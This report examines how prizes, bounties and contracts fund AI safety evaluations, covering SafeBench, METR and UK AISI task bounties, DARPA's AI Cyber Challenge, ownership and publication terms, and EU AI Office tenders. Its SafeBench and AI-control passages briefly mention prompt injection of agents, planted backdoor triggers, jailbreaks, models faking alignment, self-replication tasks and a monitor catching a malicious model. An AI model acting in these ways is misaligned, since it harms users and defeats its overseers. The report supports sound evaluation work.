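The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, opened the SafeBench competition in March 2024 with money from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. Entrants had eleven months to submit a benchmark in one of four areas: robustness (reliability under attack or in unusual situations), monitoring (detecting misuse and unexpected behaviour), alignment (getting models to act on human values that are hard to specify) and safety applications (using machine learning to reduce wider risks). The rules required each benchmark to separate safety from general capability, so that the contest would not simply encourage people to build stronger models. Entrants had to publish their code and data unless the organisers made an exception for a dangerous subject.

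The four judges were Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, Bo Li of the University of Chicago, Mark Greaves of AI2050 and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety itself. They considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be and how easily others could evaluate the measurements. SafeBench was therefore a relative prize, and no team could check in advance whether its work would qualify.

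Nearly 100 entries arrived, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, and eight of them shared $250,000. Three won $50,000 each:

- Cybench contains 40 professional-level tasks from "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.
- AgentDojo tests whether an AI agent obeys malicious instructions that an attacker has hidden in the data it reads.
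- BackdoorLLM compares ways of planting a secret trigger in a language model.

The other five won $20,000 each. They covered attacks on web applications (CVE-Bench), attempts to bypass a model's safeguards with text and images (JailBreakV), models that only pretend to be aligned (Poser), models' knowledge of their own situation (SAD) and errors in biology protocols (BioLP-bench).

Several winners came from well-established groups. Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* credits Cybench to a team of students working under three Stanford professors. Invariant Labs, a company, built AgentDojo with ETH Zurich. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, one of the evaluators OpenAI has since hired, co-wrote SAD. But Igor Ivanov wrote BioLP-bench alone, so an individual could win too.

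By the time of the award, the American and British government institutes and Anthropic had all used Cybench to evaluate frontier models. The Center for AI Safety reported no such use for the other winners.

### What the prize money changed

The institutes used Cybench before it won, so the prize cannot have caused them to adopt it, though it may have encouraged the team to build it. SafeBench excluded benchmarks released before the contest opened, but it accepted papers that teams had published since then for other reasons. Invariant Labs and ETH Zurich released AgentDojo in 2024 and presented it that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, before the SafeBench deadline. A NeurIPS paper is valuable to an academic even without prize money, and if the team would have built AgentDojo anyway, the whole $50,000 prize was rent.

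The odds also suggest that money was not the main motive. Nearly 100 entries competed for $250,000, an average of about $2,500 each. If a benchmark cost $30,000 in salaries and computing (an invented figure), a team would need a 60% chance of a first prize to break even, and a second prize would leave it $10,000 short. The Center for AI Safety lists 27 authors for Cybench, so an equal split of its prize would have given each about $1,850. Universities, grants and employers probably paid for most of the work.

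A prize for existing work can still be useful if it attracts other people to the subject. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022), a literature review for Open Philanthropy, reports stronger evidence for prizes that recognise past achievements than for prizes that set a target. Research topics that win recognition prizes later attract more publications and more newcomers. But a researcher who needs a year to develop an idea will respond only if the prize is likely to exist when the work is finished.

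The same organiser had earlier announced a contest for benchmark ideas, open until August 2023, with prizes of $50,000 to $100,000 each and between $100,000 and $500,000 in total. According to a reply under the Center for AI Safety's announcement, the organisers cancelled it, and the person replying thought the funding had been cut. Anyone who had already started work on a benchmark for the contest lost their buyer. The vaccine donors had made binding agreements to prevent such a loss.

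Two contests in 2022 paid for earlier-stage work. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, asked for ways to make a model report what it knows even when a false answer would look better to its trainers, a problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). It received 197 proposals and gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, with smaller awards bringing the total to $274,000. The Inverse Scaling Prize asked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Its organisers could have awarded up to $250,000 but gave only 11 third prizes of $5,000 each. When judges have this much discretion, a team can't easily predict what good work will earn.

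### Buying tests one task at a time

METR and Britain's AISI bought individual tasks meant to reveal dangerous abilities, such as a model copying itself to new servers. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. An agent is a system that carries out a series of steps on a computer with little supervision.

METR's *Bounty* originally offered a 10% chance of $200 for an idea, $200 for a detailed specification, and, for a finished task, about three times the cost of hiring a professional to do it. METR later set a base rate of $300 for each hour a professional would need, so a ten-hour task earned about $3,000. It could add up to 50% for tasks that were unusual, relevant to a threat and easy to run. Time spent waiting for a computer didn't count, and METR might pay less for repeated or untested steps. According to METR's *Introduction*, it had paid out more than $100,000 by the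 time it closed the scheme to new submissions in November 2024. At the base rate, $100,000 would pay for about 33 ten-hour tasks.

UK AISI ran its bounty in two stages. Applicants first submitted a design, and AISI extended the deadline by two weeks to mid-December 2024 because interest was higher than expected. Applicants whose designs passed a staff review received £2,000 for computing and had until March 2025 to build the task. AISI expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development for successful tasks, or £3,000 to £15,000 each, which implies roughly 30 to 75 hours of work per task. AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* required builders to use Inspect, the institute's open-source testing software.

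| | SafeBench | METR's bounty | AISI's bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | A complete benchmark | A task for an AI agent | A task for an AI agent, or software that improves an agent's performance |
| Payment | $20,000 or $50,000 | $300 per hour a professional would need, plus up to 50% | £100–£200 per hour of development |
| Money before completion | None | $200 for an accepted specification | £2,000 for computing |
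| Quality check | Four judges | A trial run by someone other than the author, then METR's review | Staff review of the design and of the finished task |

METR paid for a task's difficulty, while AISI paid largely for effort. METR's approach is closer to paying for results, because a quick builder earns as much as a slow one, but it gives the builder a reason to exaggerate how hard the task is. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) describes how the contributor had to recruit a tester, and both of them earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor vouched for both people's honesty but disliked the incentive. METR's data listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

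METR made the final time estimates itself, which limited the scope for exaggeration. When abstractapplic reran METR's analysis using only tasks that METR had timed with its own testers, the overall trend in AI ability barely changed. Inflated hours therefore probably did little damage to the research, although METR may have overpaid for some tasks. Paying by the hour, as AISI does, instead gives entrants an incentive to claim more development time than the work took.

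METR considered quality assurance the main difficulty in assessing submissions. An agent might fail a task because the instructions were ambiguous or the scoring program rejected a correct answer in an unexpected format. It might pass because the author had overlooked a shortcut or because the solution was in its training data. METR therefore required someone other than the author to work through each task and log their progress. The author and tester could divide the bounty however they liked, according to METR's *Quality Assurance*.

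Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote METR's study, told abstractapplic that METR had spent more than $150,000 on timing people as they attempted the tasks, on top of the bounties. A government that budgets only for prize money could leave out half the cost of a usable test suite.

METR also told contributors to keep tasks and solutions off the public web, whereas SafeBench normally required publication. Publication lets everyone inspect and improve a benchmark, but the questions can then end up in models' training data. Keeping tasks secret was difficult with outside contributors. Kwa wanted 170 high-quality private tasks for METR's study, but the suite supplied only 32 that METR classed as fully private. Even those were private only if contributors did not reuse their ideas elsewhere, which abstractapplic pointed out METR could hardly check.

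METR's *Pausing the Bounty* gives no reason for the closure, but it invites people to apply for contract work building tasks. AISI also used a contract in the same field in 2025. The notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, records an award, made without prior publication, for research and evaluations. Quality counted for 70% of the score and price for 20%. Both organisations may have found contracts easier once they knew whom to hire. METR had described its bounty from the start as a way to find promising recruits.

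Neither METR nor AISI gave an acceptance rate in its public notices. Without one, prospective entrants can't estimate their chance of being paid, and a government can't estimate how much unpaid work went into each task the two organisations bought.

### Who can do the work, and who can afford to enter

Building a good safety test takes someone who understands the danger, such as a virologist or a professional hacker, and someone who can turn that knowledge into reliable software. They also need access to the models worth testing and, for some weapons risks, a security clearance. Few people or teams have all of these, and those who do can often find well-paid work at an AI developer.

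Bounties attracted newcomers. *Getting started with model evaluations* (2024) is by someone who discovered AISI's bounty two days before the deadline, while taking an introductory course in AI safety, and decided to enter despite having little experience with Inspect. Arcadia Impact's *AI Evaluations*, a London event in support of the bounty, had 49 sign-ups and offered £3,400 in prizes of its own. Apart Research, which runs weekend research contests, says it helped METR outsource the creation of hundreds of tasks while looking for people to hire. These accounts don't show how many newcomers produced something usable.

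Entry is easiest when the model is public. Anyone can download OpenAI's gpt-oss, and a safety contest built around it drew more than 600 submissions, according to ndurner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. A public contest cannot offer the same access to an unreleased model. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, suggested in 2023 that developers could instead invite vetted testers to work on private systems, with tools to inspect a model's internal activity or train it further. This would give testers the access they need but lose much of the advantage of an open contest, because the organiser would have to choose the entrants first.

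Payment terms exclude some people who have the skills. SafeBench announced its winners 13 months after it opened and paid losing entrants nothing. A professor with a salary and a grant can wait that long, but a freelance security tester may not be able to. AISI's £2,000 advance helped with computing costs, but applicants still had to support themselves while they built the task. METR warned that it might be unable to pay people in countries under US sanctions, or people in the United States on visas that did not permit paid work. The visa restriction could affect many foreign graduate students who would otherwise be well suited to these projects.

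Prizes can also attract too many low-quality entries. The organisers of a contest on the platform Zindi removed thousands of duplicate or barely altered attacks on AI models before ranking the entrants. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its payments for reported bugs in January 2026, according to *Curl shutters bug bounty program to stop AI slop*. AI-generated and poorly researched reports had taken up too much of his team's time, and a recent batch of seven contained no security vulnerabilities. As AI makes plausible submissions easier to produce, more of the work of a bounty falls on its reviewers. A short design stage like AISI's helps, because staff can reject a weak idea before anyone builds it.

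### What is known about other innovation prizes

Kudymowa and colleagues found very little good evidence on whether target-setting prizes increase innovation. The only study that had tried to establish a causal effect examined nearly 2,000 awards and 15,000 entries in England in the 19th and early 20th centuries, and found that prizes increased the number of patents. Most of the other evidence consists of case studies, which can't show what inventors would have done without the prize. Failed prizes are also easier to forget than successful ones. AI Impacts' *Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022) lists several famous successes, including Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic, but describes its data as incomplete.

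A prize's prestige seems to matter more than its size. Kudymowa and colleagues found only a weak relationship between cash and innovative activity, and concluded that prestigious medals gave stronger incentives than money. A 2022 study by Rethink Priorities reports that participation in the Center for AI Safety's earlier prizes depended heavily on whether the topic belonged to mainstream research. The study recommends waiting for a well-cited paper to define a problem before offering a very large prize for it. That advice suits a university team choosing its next publication, but is less useful to a government that needs a test for a danger nobody has written about yet. Prestige is also a weak incentive for specialists whose work must stay secret.

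When a prize has fewer competitors, each has a better chance of winning and tends to work harder, but the organiser is less likely to receive an exceptional solution. A large field therefore suits problems where nobody knows which approach will work, while a few committed teams would probably be enough for a routine set of test questions.

Kudymowa and colleagues estimate that large target-setting prizes attract private spending worth two to ten times their cash value. At that rate, SafeBench entrants would have put in $500,000 to $2.5 million of work, or roughly $5,000 to $25,000 per entry. This is only a rough guide, but it explains why prizes look cheap to funders. Someone still pays for the losing entries, and some of that work duplicates what other teams have done. If universities and charities pay, a government prize may use up money that would otherwise have supported other safety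 research.

In its original scheme, METR reduced duplication by publishing a list of task ideas, asking contributors to announce their plans, and approving specifications before anyone built a task. METR also told contributors in advance how much a finished task would earn. These steps made the bounty more like a series of small contracts, which is probably the better model when the buyer knows what it needs.

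### When a prize fits, and the problem of early sharing

Delaney argues in *AI safety prizes* that a prize works well when the winner is hard to predict, judges can easily verify a solution, and the funder wants publicity. Safety tests are often hard to verify because it is hard to judge their construct validity, meaning whether they measure what they are meant to measure. Solutions to some narrower problems are easier to verify. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 in prizes in a contest to find a trigger that the organisers had planted in a public model. The organisers knew the answer, so they could check an entry immediately.

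Delaney is most optimistic about hardware for verifying how data centres use their computing power, for which a funder could write a detailed specification and even promise to buy a fixed number of devices. He is pessimistic about specifying a solution to alignment. He places AI control between the two. This field studies how to prevent harm from a model that may be working against its users. A funder might offer a reward for a weaker model that can catch a stronger model's malicious actions at a stated reliability, using limited computing power. The funder would still need to guard against entrants who optimise for the measure rather than for safety.

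He also suggests that prizes suit donors whose investments are growing quickly, because the donors can keep the prize money invested until somebody wins. A commenter on the essay replied that this helps only if the donor expects a higher return than the entrant does. If both expect to double their money in a year, the entrant values £1 million now as much as £2 million next year. Many safety researchers have no such investments, but they may still need the money sooner to pay salaries.

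Delaney raises a serious objection to his own proposal. Teams that hope to win have a reason to hide early results, useful software and failed approaches, so their rivals repeat the same work. This secrecy could do a lot of harm in safety evaluation, where a new way of testing models is most valuable when every evaluator can use it. However, one study in Kudymowa and colleagues' review found that prizes increased the number and diversity of researchers' collaborations, but researchers can collaborate closely within a team and still keep their results from everyone else.

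SafeBench avoided part of the problem by letting teams publish before the deadline and still enter, so the AgentDojo researchers lost nothing by releasing their work early. However, the rules did not reward teams for sharing an unfinished benchmark, and a contest that pays only the first team to reach a target would penalise even early publication. Delaney proposes smaller prizes for partial results and informative failures, on condition that teams share them. This would also get money to poorer teams sooner, but the judges would have to assess more work, much of it before anyone could tell whether it was useful.

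## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and the terms for sharing results

Between 2023 and 2025, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA offered $29.5 million in prizes through its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) for AI systems that could find and repair software flaws. It required every finalist to publish its system, which directly addresses the worry that contestants will hide their work. The contest paid for defensive tools rather than evaluations of whether an AI model is dangerous. It is still informative because it was public and large, it concerned AI, and the organisers could check most of the results by machine.

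To rank the entrants, DARPA had to build its own test. Its organisers planted flaws in real programs and wrote software to check the answers. In a contest for safety evaluations, the entries would themselves be tests, so the buyer would need a different way to judge them.

### Stages, money and entrants

The contestants built "cyber reasoning systems", programs that search code for vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) and patch them without human help. They worked on open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse, and which runs much of America's critical infrastructure.

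DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) set out awards in three stages. Up to seven small American firms would receive $1 million each for a concept paper of no more than 20 pages. The seven best systems in the August 2024 semifinal would earn $2 million each. The top three in the final a year later would win $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

The awards to small firms were push funding in the form of a prize, because DARPA was paying for a plan. They replaced an earlier track under the federal Small Business Innovation Research programme, which funds small companies, and DARPA (2023) encouraged firms that had applied to the old track to reuse their material. Feasibility and technical approach counted for 70% of the marks, and the plan to release the code counted for 10%. DARPA (2024) made all seven awards in March, so nearly a quarter of the prize money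 went out before the semifinal. The recipients listed by ExecutiveBiz include Trail of Bits and Shellphish, which both reached the final. Trail of Bits finished second, bringing its winnings over the three stages to $6 million.

This schedule suited teams without patient investors, because each payment could fund the next stage of work. It also made a fairly weak promise more tolerable. DARPA could revise the terms without notice, and the government owed no prize unless DARPA had appropriated funds available to pay it. AIxCC teams had less protection than the vaccine manufacturers, but finalists never waited more than about a year between payments.

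Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), some of whom were members of competing teams, count 42 entrants in *SoK*. The prize money came to about $700,000 per entrant, compared with about $2,500 in SafeBench, so a team could plausibly treat the AI Cyber Challenge prizes as funding for the work.

AI companies covered some of the other costs. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every finalist $50,000 in model credits, or $1.05 million in all. Microsoft provided cloud computing credits for the semifinal. DARPA gave each finalist $100,000 of cloud computing for development, and in the scored round each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. Staff time was probably the largest expense left to the teams. The companies that supplied these resources could not compete,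 so none of them could recover its donation through prize money.

### Scoring and results

In the final, a system proved a flaw by supplying an input that made the program crash or misbehave in a way the organisers could reproduce. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a proof earned up to 2 points and a working patch up to 6. Correctly judging somebody else's report of a flaw earned up to 1 point. A system could gain up to 7 more points by correctly matching a proof, a patch and a report, but it lost as many for a wrong match. The value of a proof or a patch fell by up to half as the deadline approached.

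The organisers then multiplied each score by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of the team's submissions that were accurate. A team that was right half the time lost only 6% of its points, while a team that was right one time in five lost 41%. DARPA could be lenient because software rejected many of the bad entries. A buyer of safety tests would probably want a steeper penalty, since experts would have to read each bad submission.

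A patch had to stop every known input that triggered the flaw, including those submitted by rival teams, so the contestants helped check one another's work. The patched program also had to pass its ordinary tests. In the semifinal, a team had to prove a flaw itself before it could earn points for a patch, which penalised systems that were better at repair than at discovery. DARPA dropped that requirement for the final and held three unscored practice rounds. Running the contest in stages let DARPA correct its specification, which a buyer cannot easily do after signing a single long contract.

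The finalists found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal, teams had found 37% and patched 25%. The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote 11 patches for such flaws. They spent about $152 per task on average, which evidently covers the cost of running the systems but not of building them.

| Finalist | Background | Final score | Prize in the final |
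|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Mixed (universities and Samsung Research) | 392.8 | $4 million |
| Trail of Bits | Industry | 219.4 | $3 million |
| Theori | Industry | 210.7 | $1.5 million |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | Academic | 153.7 | None |
| Shellphish | Academic | 135.9 | None |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Academic | 105.0 | None |
| Lacrosse | Industry | 9.6 | None |

These scores are a poor guide to which team had the best ideas. Zhang and colleagues note that a low score might reflect an outage or a bad choice of strategy. They also found 34 of the 63 planted flaws under laboratory conditions using fuzzing, a standard technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. A team that reliably applied standard techniques would have finished in the top three. DARPA got a good deal of useful, dependable engineering for its money, but a funder hoping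 for a new scientific method should not assume that the highest score identifies one.

Automatic checks also missed faulty patches. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two general patching agents and had experts review the patches that passed every automated check. The experts rejected 20 of 53 patches from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. Some of the rejected patches hid the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. The two agents used about $120 and $222 of language-model time, while each review took a week of expert work. If a field chosen partly because its results can be verified needs this much human judgement, a buyer of safety tests should expect to need at least as much.

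### The release condition and what followed

A team that accepted a semifinal prize had to release its semifinal and final systems, including code and trained models, under a recognised open-source licence within two weeks of the final. A team that trained its own model had to publish the weights but could keep the training data private if the organisers had access to it. The requirement did not apply to outside commercial products or to intellectual property that existed before the March 2024 kickoff, which came more than seven months after DARPA announced the contest. The early awards to small firms carried no release condition.

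DARPA had a practical way to make finalists publish their systems. They had to give DARPA everything needed to build and run the systems, and the rules warned that DARPA might publish a system itself if the team failed to. Four teams released their code on the day of the results, and DARPA later confirmed that all seven had released theirs.

Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *OSS-CRS* that more than six months later the systems were still "largely unusable outside their original teams". Each team had built its own version of the same supporting software and designed its system as a single block, so parts were hard to extract. The systems also depended on a cloud environment that the organisers had since shut down. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Four teams had added a version, or at least instructions, for running their systems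 locally.

Chin and colleagues, most of whom work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning Team Atlanta, built a common platform and moved the team's system onto it. They then found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them serious, in eight open-source projects. This shows that the released code had value, but the people who made it usable already knew it well and have an interest in promoting their own platform.

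The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, arranged for the security firm Ada Logics to check the flaws that teams had reported during the contest, and says the firm reproduced and confirmed 27 issues. According to a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev, the foundation has also set up a group to host and develop the tools, and one finalist's system has found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. But Cybersecurity Dive describes efforts to reach the operators of critical infrastructure as still "nascent".

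DARPA and its partner, the health research agency ARPA-H, anticipated some of this and added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that used their systems on important real-world software. The addition was about 5% of the original prize money, and it paid for use, which the release condition could not guarantee. A funder of open test suites should probably set aside a larger share for documentation and maintenance and, before making the last payment, test whether an outsider can run the suite.

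### Three ownership rules

A contract for a test suite can give the buyer ownership, let the performer (the person or organisation doing the work) keep ownership and license the suite to the buyer, or make payment conditional on open release. Clancy and colleagues count the benefits of property rights as part of a performer's expected reward, along with money and reputation. A performer takes part only if the expected reward exceeds the costs of doing the work, so a buyer that takes away some of the property rights usually has to pay more.

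Suppose, using invented figures, that a laboratory would spend $2 million building a test suite. If it keeps ownership, it expects to make a further $800,000 in profit by licensing the suite to other customers. If it has to release the suite openly, it can still earn $300,000 by helping people use it. If the government takes ownership and the laboratory can't reuse the work, it earns nothing more.

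| Ownership rule | Later profit | Smallest payment the laboratory will accept |
|---|---|---|
| Performer owns and licenses | $0.8 million | $1.2 million |
| Open release | $0.3 million | $1.7 million |
| Buyer owns | None | $2.0 million |

The laboratory would refuse the work without the extra $500,000 for open release, so that payment is not rent. The risk of overpayment is in the first line of the table, where a government that pays the full $2 million and also lets the laboratory keep the suite gives it $800,000 in rent. Competitive bidding would remove most of that rent, but only if several laboratories can do the job.

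In a prize contest, the minimum prize depends on who has to release their work. For example, four equally good laboratories might each spend $2 million for a one-in-four chance at a single prize, with the losing suites selling as well as the winning one. If every laboratory keeps ownership, the prize must be at least $4.8 million. If only the winner has to release its suite, the minimum rises to $5.3 million, because the prize has to replace the winner's lost $500,000. If all four have to release their suites, the minimum is $6.8 million, because the prize has to replace that income for each of them. AIxCC used the cheaper release condition, letting teams eliminated in the semifinal keep their code private.

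Buyer ownership does little to discourage a university group or a consultancy that relies on fees, but it will deter a company that hopes to build a product. Follow-up work then depends on the agency, which can give the suite to every evaluator and hire a competitor to update it, or leave it unused because its staff have no time to maintain it. The performer can earn later income only from the experience and reputation it has gained. Buyer ownership makes most sense for tests that involve classified information, which the performer could not have sold widely anyway.

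Performer ownership attracts companies with existing technology, since they don't have to give it up. The owner also has a reason to fix mistakes and write new versions, which is valuable for a product that goes out of date quickly. But other evaluators have to pay for access and may not be able to modify what they buy. The government can also face hold-up, because the owner can raise the price of the next version once government staff have built their procedures around a suite. The government can protect itself by using the first contract to set the price of updates and secure the right to hire someone else if the owner stops making them.

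Open release lets anyone inspect, correct and extend the work. Zhang and colleagues could compare the finalists' methods in detail partly because they had all seven codebases. The rule suits academics, who gain reputation from publication, and it did not deter every company, since three of the seven AIxCC finalists came from industry. The exemption for existing technology probably helped, although it also gave firms a reason to keep their best components in the exempt part. The entry figures do not include firms that stayed away because of the rule, so nobody can say how much it reduced competition.

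A team that gives up licence fees can still charge for hosting, support or custom work, although under a permissive licence its rivals can sell the same services. DARPA wanted the contest to seed new software companies, and *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's own paper, mentions support to help finalists commercialise their systems after the contest. Some of the income may also go to language model providers, because the released systems rely on commercial models and so increase demand for them. Chin and colleagues note that without spending controls a single run can cost more than $1,000 an hour.

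A buyer could require open release of a test suite's scoring software and method but keep the questions private. AIxCC's rules for custom models are a workable precedent, because teams published the model and showed the training data only to the organisers.

### The American defaults

If an American agency sets no special ownership terms, who owns the results depends on the kind of agreement it signs. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets a contractor or grantee keep ownership of inventions it makes with federal research money. In return, the government gets a free licence to use the invention or have others use it on its behalf. The Act also gives agencies "march-in" rights to require further licences if, for example, the owner does not take reasonable steps to bring the invention into use. Agencies never exercised these rights in the Act's first four decades, so march-in is a weak safeguard for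 a buyer that needs an evaluation suite updated quickly.

Bayh-Dole covers inventions that a patent or similar right could protect. It might apply to a new technique for detecting a model that deliberately underperforms. But a test suite consists mostly of questions, answer keys and scoring software, which copyright and trade secrecy protect, so the data-rights clauses in federal contracts matter more.

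The standard clause for civilian agencies, "Rights in Data—General", gives the government unlimited rights in most data and software that a contractor first produces under the contract. The agency can use, change and publish the material, and let others do the same. The contractor can normally keep using and selling it too. If the agency lets the contractor claim copyright, the government's licence narrows so that it can still distribute the test questions to the public but not the software. An official who grants that permission as a routine courtesy could therefore leave the government unable to publish the program that scores the answers.

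Material the contractor developed earlier at its own expense gets stronger protection. If an evaluator adapts a question bank it already owns, the government may pay for the adaptation but receive only restricted rights in the most valuable part. A careful buyer would ask bidders to list such material before signing, as DARPA did when it asked small firms to identify anything they expected to exempt from release.

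Defence contracts tie the government's rights more closely to who paid. For non-commercial software, the government gets unlimited rights if it funded all the development, and restricted rights if the contractor did. If both contributed, the government can usually share the software for its own purposes for five years, after which it gets unlimited rights. For commercial products, agencies generally accept the seller's ordinary licence.

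An agency that wants full control can use a "special works" clause, which stops the contractor from releasing the work without permission and allows the agency to demand the copyright. A research grant usually leaves copyright with the grantee and gives the government a free licence for federal purposes. Under an "other transaction", a flexible agreement that DARPA often uses, the parties can negotiate their own terms. The government began rewriting its procurement regulations in 2025, so a buyer should check the current wording of these clauses.

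DARPA ran AIxCC under the prize authority of the America COMPETES Act, which forbids the government to take an interest in a contestant's intellectual property without written consent. Because DARPA could not demand the winning code afterwards, it had to put the release condition in the rules and have the teams accept it in exchange for the semifinal prize. A government that offers a prize for a test suite without such a condition could pay the winner and have no right to use the suite.

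### Publication rights

The right to use a test suite does not ensure that anyone will publish the results. An agency with unlimited rights in a report can publish it but does not have to. Under the general civilian clause, a contractor may publish its own findings unless the contract or another law prevents it, but defence contracts commonly require approval first. If the model is unreleased, the developer will usually have required confidentiality in return for access.

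Audits outside frontier AI show that a completed evaluation can go unreleased. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe three audits of systems in Latin America by their organisation, Eticas. The first examined a national system that used 280 variables to score 3.9 million children for risk of harm. Eticas concluded that the system in practice detected poverty, and delivered its report in March 2020, but nobody released it. A second unreleased audit covered a public system for matching job seekers to vacancies. The findings became public only in 2026, without the names of the countries.

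The third audit, commissioned by the Inter-American Development Bank, examined a system for predicting which hospital patients would deteriorate. It was published in full in 2021, although it too identified problems. An outside funder may be more willing than a system's operator to publish criticism, but three cases from one auditor are too few to establish a pattern. The authors also sell audits and want funders to require more of them. Their account is still good evidence that paying for an evaluation and receiving the report do not guarantee publication.

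Publication is much easier to agree on before anyone knows the result. Suppose a developer thinks an assessment has a one-in-five chance of going badly, and that publishing a bad result would cost it $5 million. Before the test, it would accept a publication clause for about $1 million, or less if it also valued the credit for a good result. After a bad result, it would want $5 million. A government that waited would face the same cost on average, but it would have to find the full $5 million after a bad result, when its own officials might also prefer silence. If it didn't pay, the public would see only the good results. The government also learns something by negotiating early, because a developer that privately expects a bad result will resist the clause or ask a high price for it.

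The clause should set a deadline and state what the parties may withhold. They could reasonably withhold test questions and instructions that would help an attacker, but not results that would merely embarrass the developer or the agency. The developer may also need a short delay to fix a dangerous fault before the results are shared. DARPA made a similar allowance in AIxCC, where the maintainers of the affected software received reports of real flaws privately.

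DARPA also held each finalist's code before it needed to enforce the release condition. An evaluator could likewise deposit its report with an independent body on the day it sends a copy to the agency. The contract could require that body to publish the report after 90 days, with only the agreed passages removed.

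## The European Commission's contracts for AI risk evaluation

The European Commission has paid for AI tests that it intends to keep confidential, whereas DARPA made its finalists publish their systems. In 2025 the Commission offered €9.08 million for technical help to its AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. It awarded procurement contracts under tender EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032 to groups of non-profits, consultancies and research organisations.

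### What the Commission bought

According to the European Commission's official notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the contractors help the AI Office use three articles of the Act. Article 89 allows the office to monitor whether developers comply. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model to check compliance or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning one serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a developer to reduce a risk or restrict the model's availability.

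The Commission divided the work into six lots and let organisations bid for each one separately.

| Lot | Subject | Value | Average per year over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | €1.8 million | €600,000 |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | €2.0 million | €667,000 |
| 3 | Loss of control over autonomous or deceptive systems | €1.8 million | €600,000 |
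| 4 | Harmful manipulation of people | €1.2 million | €400,000 |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination and threats to free speech | €1.2 million | €400,000 |
| 6 | Software and infrastructure for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | €360,000 |

The value of each lot comes from *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025), a post by an employee of a company that helps organisations bid for EU contracts. The values add up to the total given in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

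For the five risk lots, the contractors hold workshops with AI Office staff to build a risk model, which sets out how an AI system could contribute to a particular harm. They use this model to develop scenarios and thresholds. A threshold for biology might be the score at which an AI model helps with a difficult laboratory step as much as an experienced colleague would. The contractors then fit existing public tests into the framework, build new tools, and write a standard procedure and reporting template. The Commission can also order red-teaming or an uplift study, and it receives regular briefings on new models, incidents and testing techniques. The mix of work varies by lot.

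Setting thresholds before building tests makes sense, because a score is hard to act on if nobody has decided what level is dangerous. But the budgets are small for the number of tasks. Six organisations share the CBRN lot, so each receives an average of €100,000 a year. METR spent more than $150,000 just on timing people as they attempted its tasks, so one serious study with human participants could use up much of a year's budget.

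The Commission announced the tender in spring 2025 and opened it in July. Bids were due on 25 August, as Werner (2025) reports in *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*. Work on sociotechnical risks began in January 2026 and will continue until the end of 2028.

FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the CBRN consortium. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which specialises in governance and risk modelling. The subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for CBRN expertise and Equistamp for evaluation engineering, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for red-teaming on the manipulation lot.

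The consultancy Technopolis Group won the sociotechnical work. Its *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026) names TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult and Spark as collaborators, along with academics from Leiden and Oxford. Their tasks include a technical compliance toolkit and evaluations on request.

### Why contracts suited the work better than a prize

Clancy and colleagues favour a procurement contract when the funder can state the problem, specify the solution and identify suppliers. The Commission could do most of this. It could list the risks and the services it wanted, and it already knew many possible suppliers. The AI Office had held workshops in December 2024 and April 2025, and participants who agreed could join its Network of Evaluators (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026).

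The Commission could not specify the finished tests in the same detail. The contractors have to help decide which scenarios matter and where the thresholds should be, so the Commission is partly paying for help with writing the specification. It would have needed that specification at the outset to offer a prize for meeting a target. A prize for the best entry would have avoided this problem, but the Commission would have received several competing frameworks when it needed one that its staff could apply consistently.

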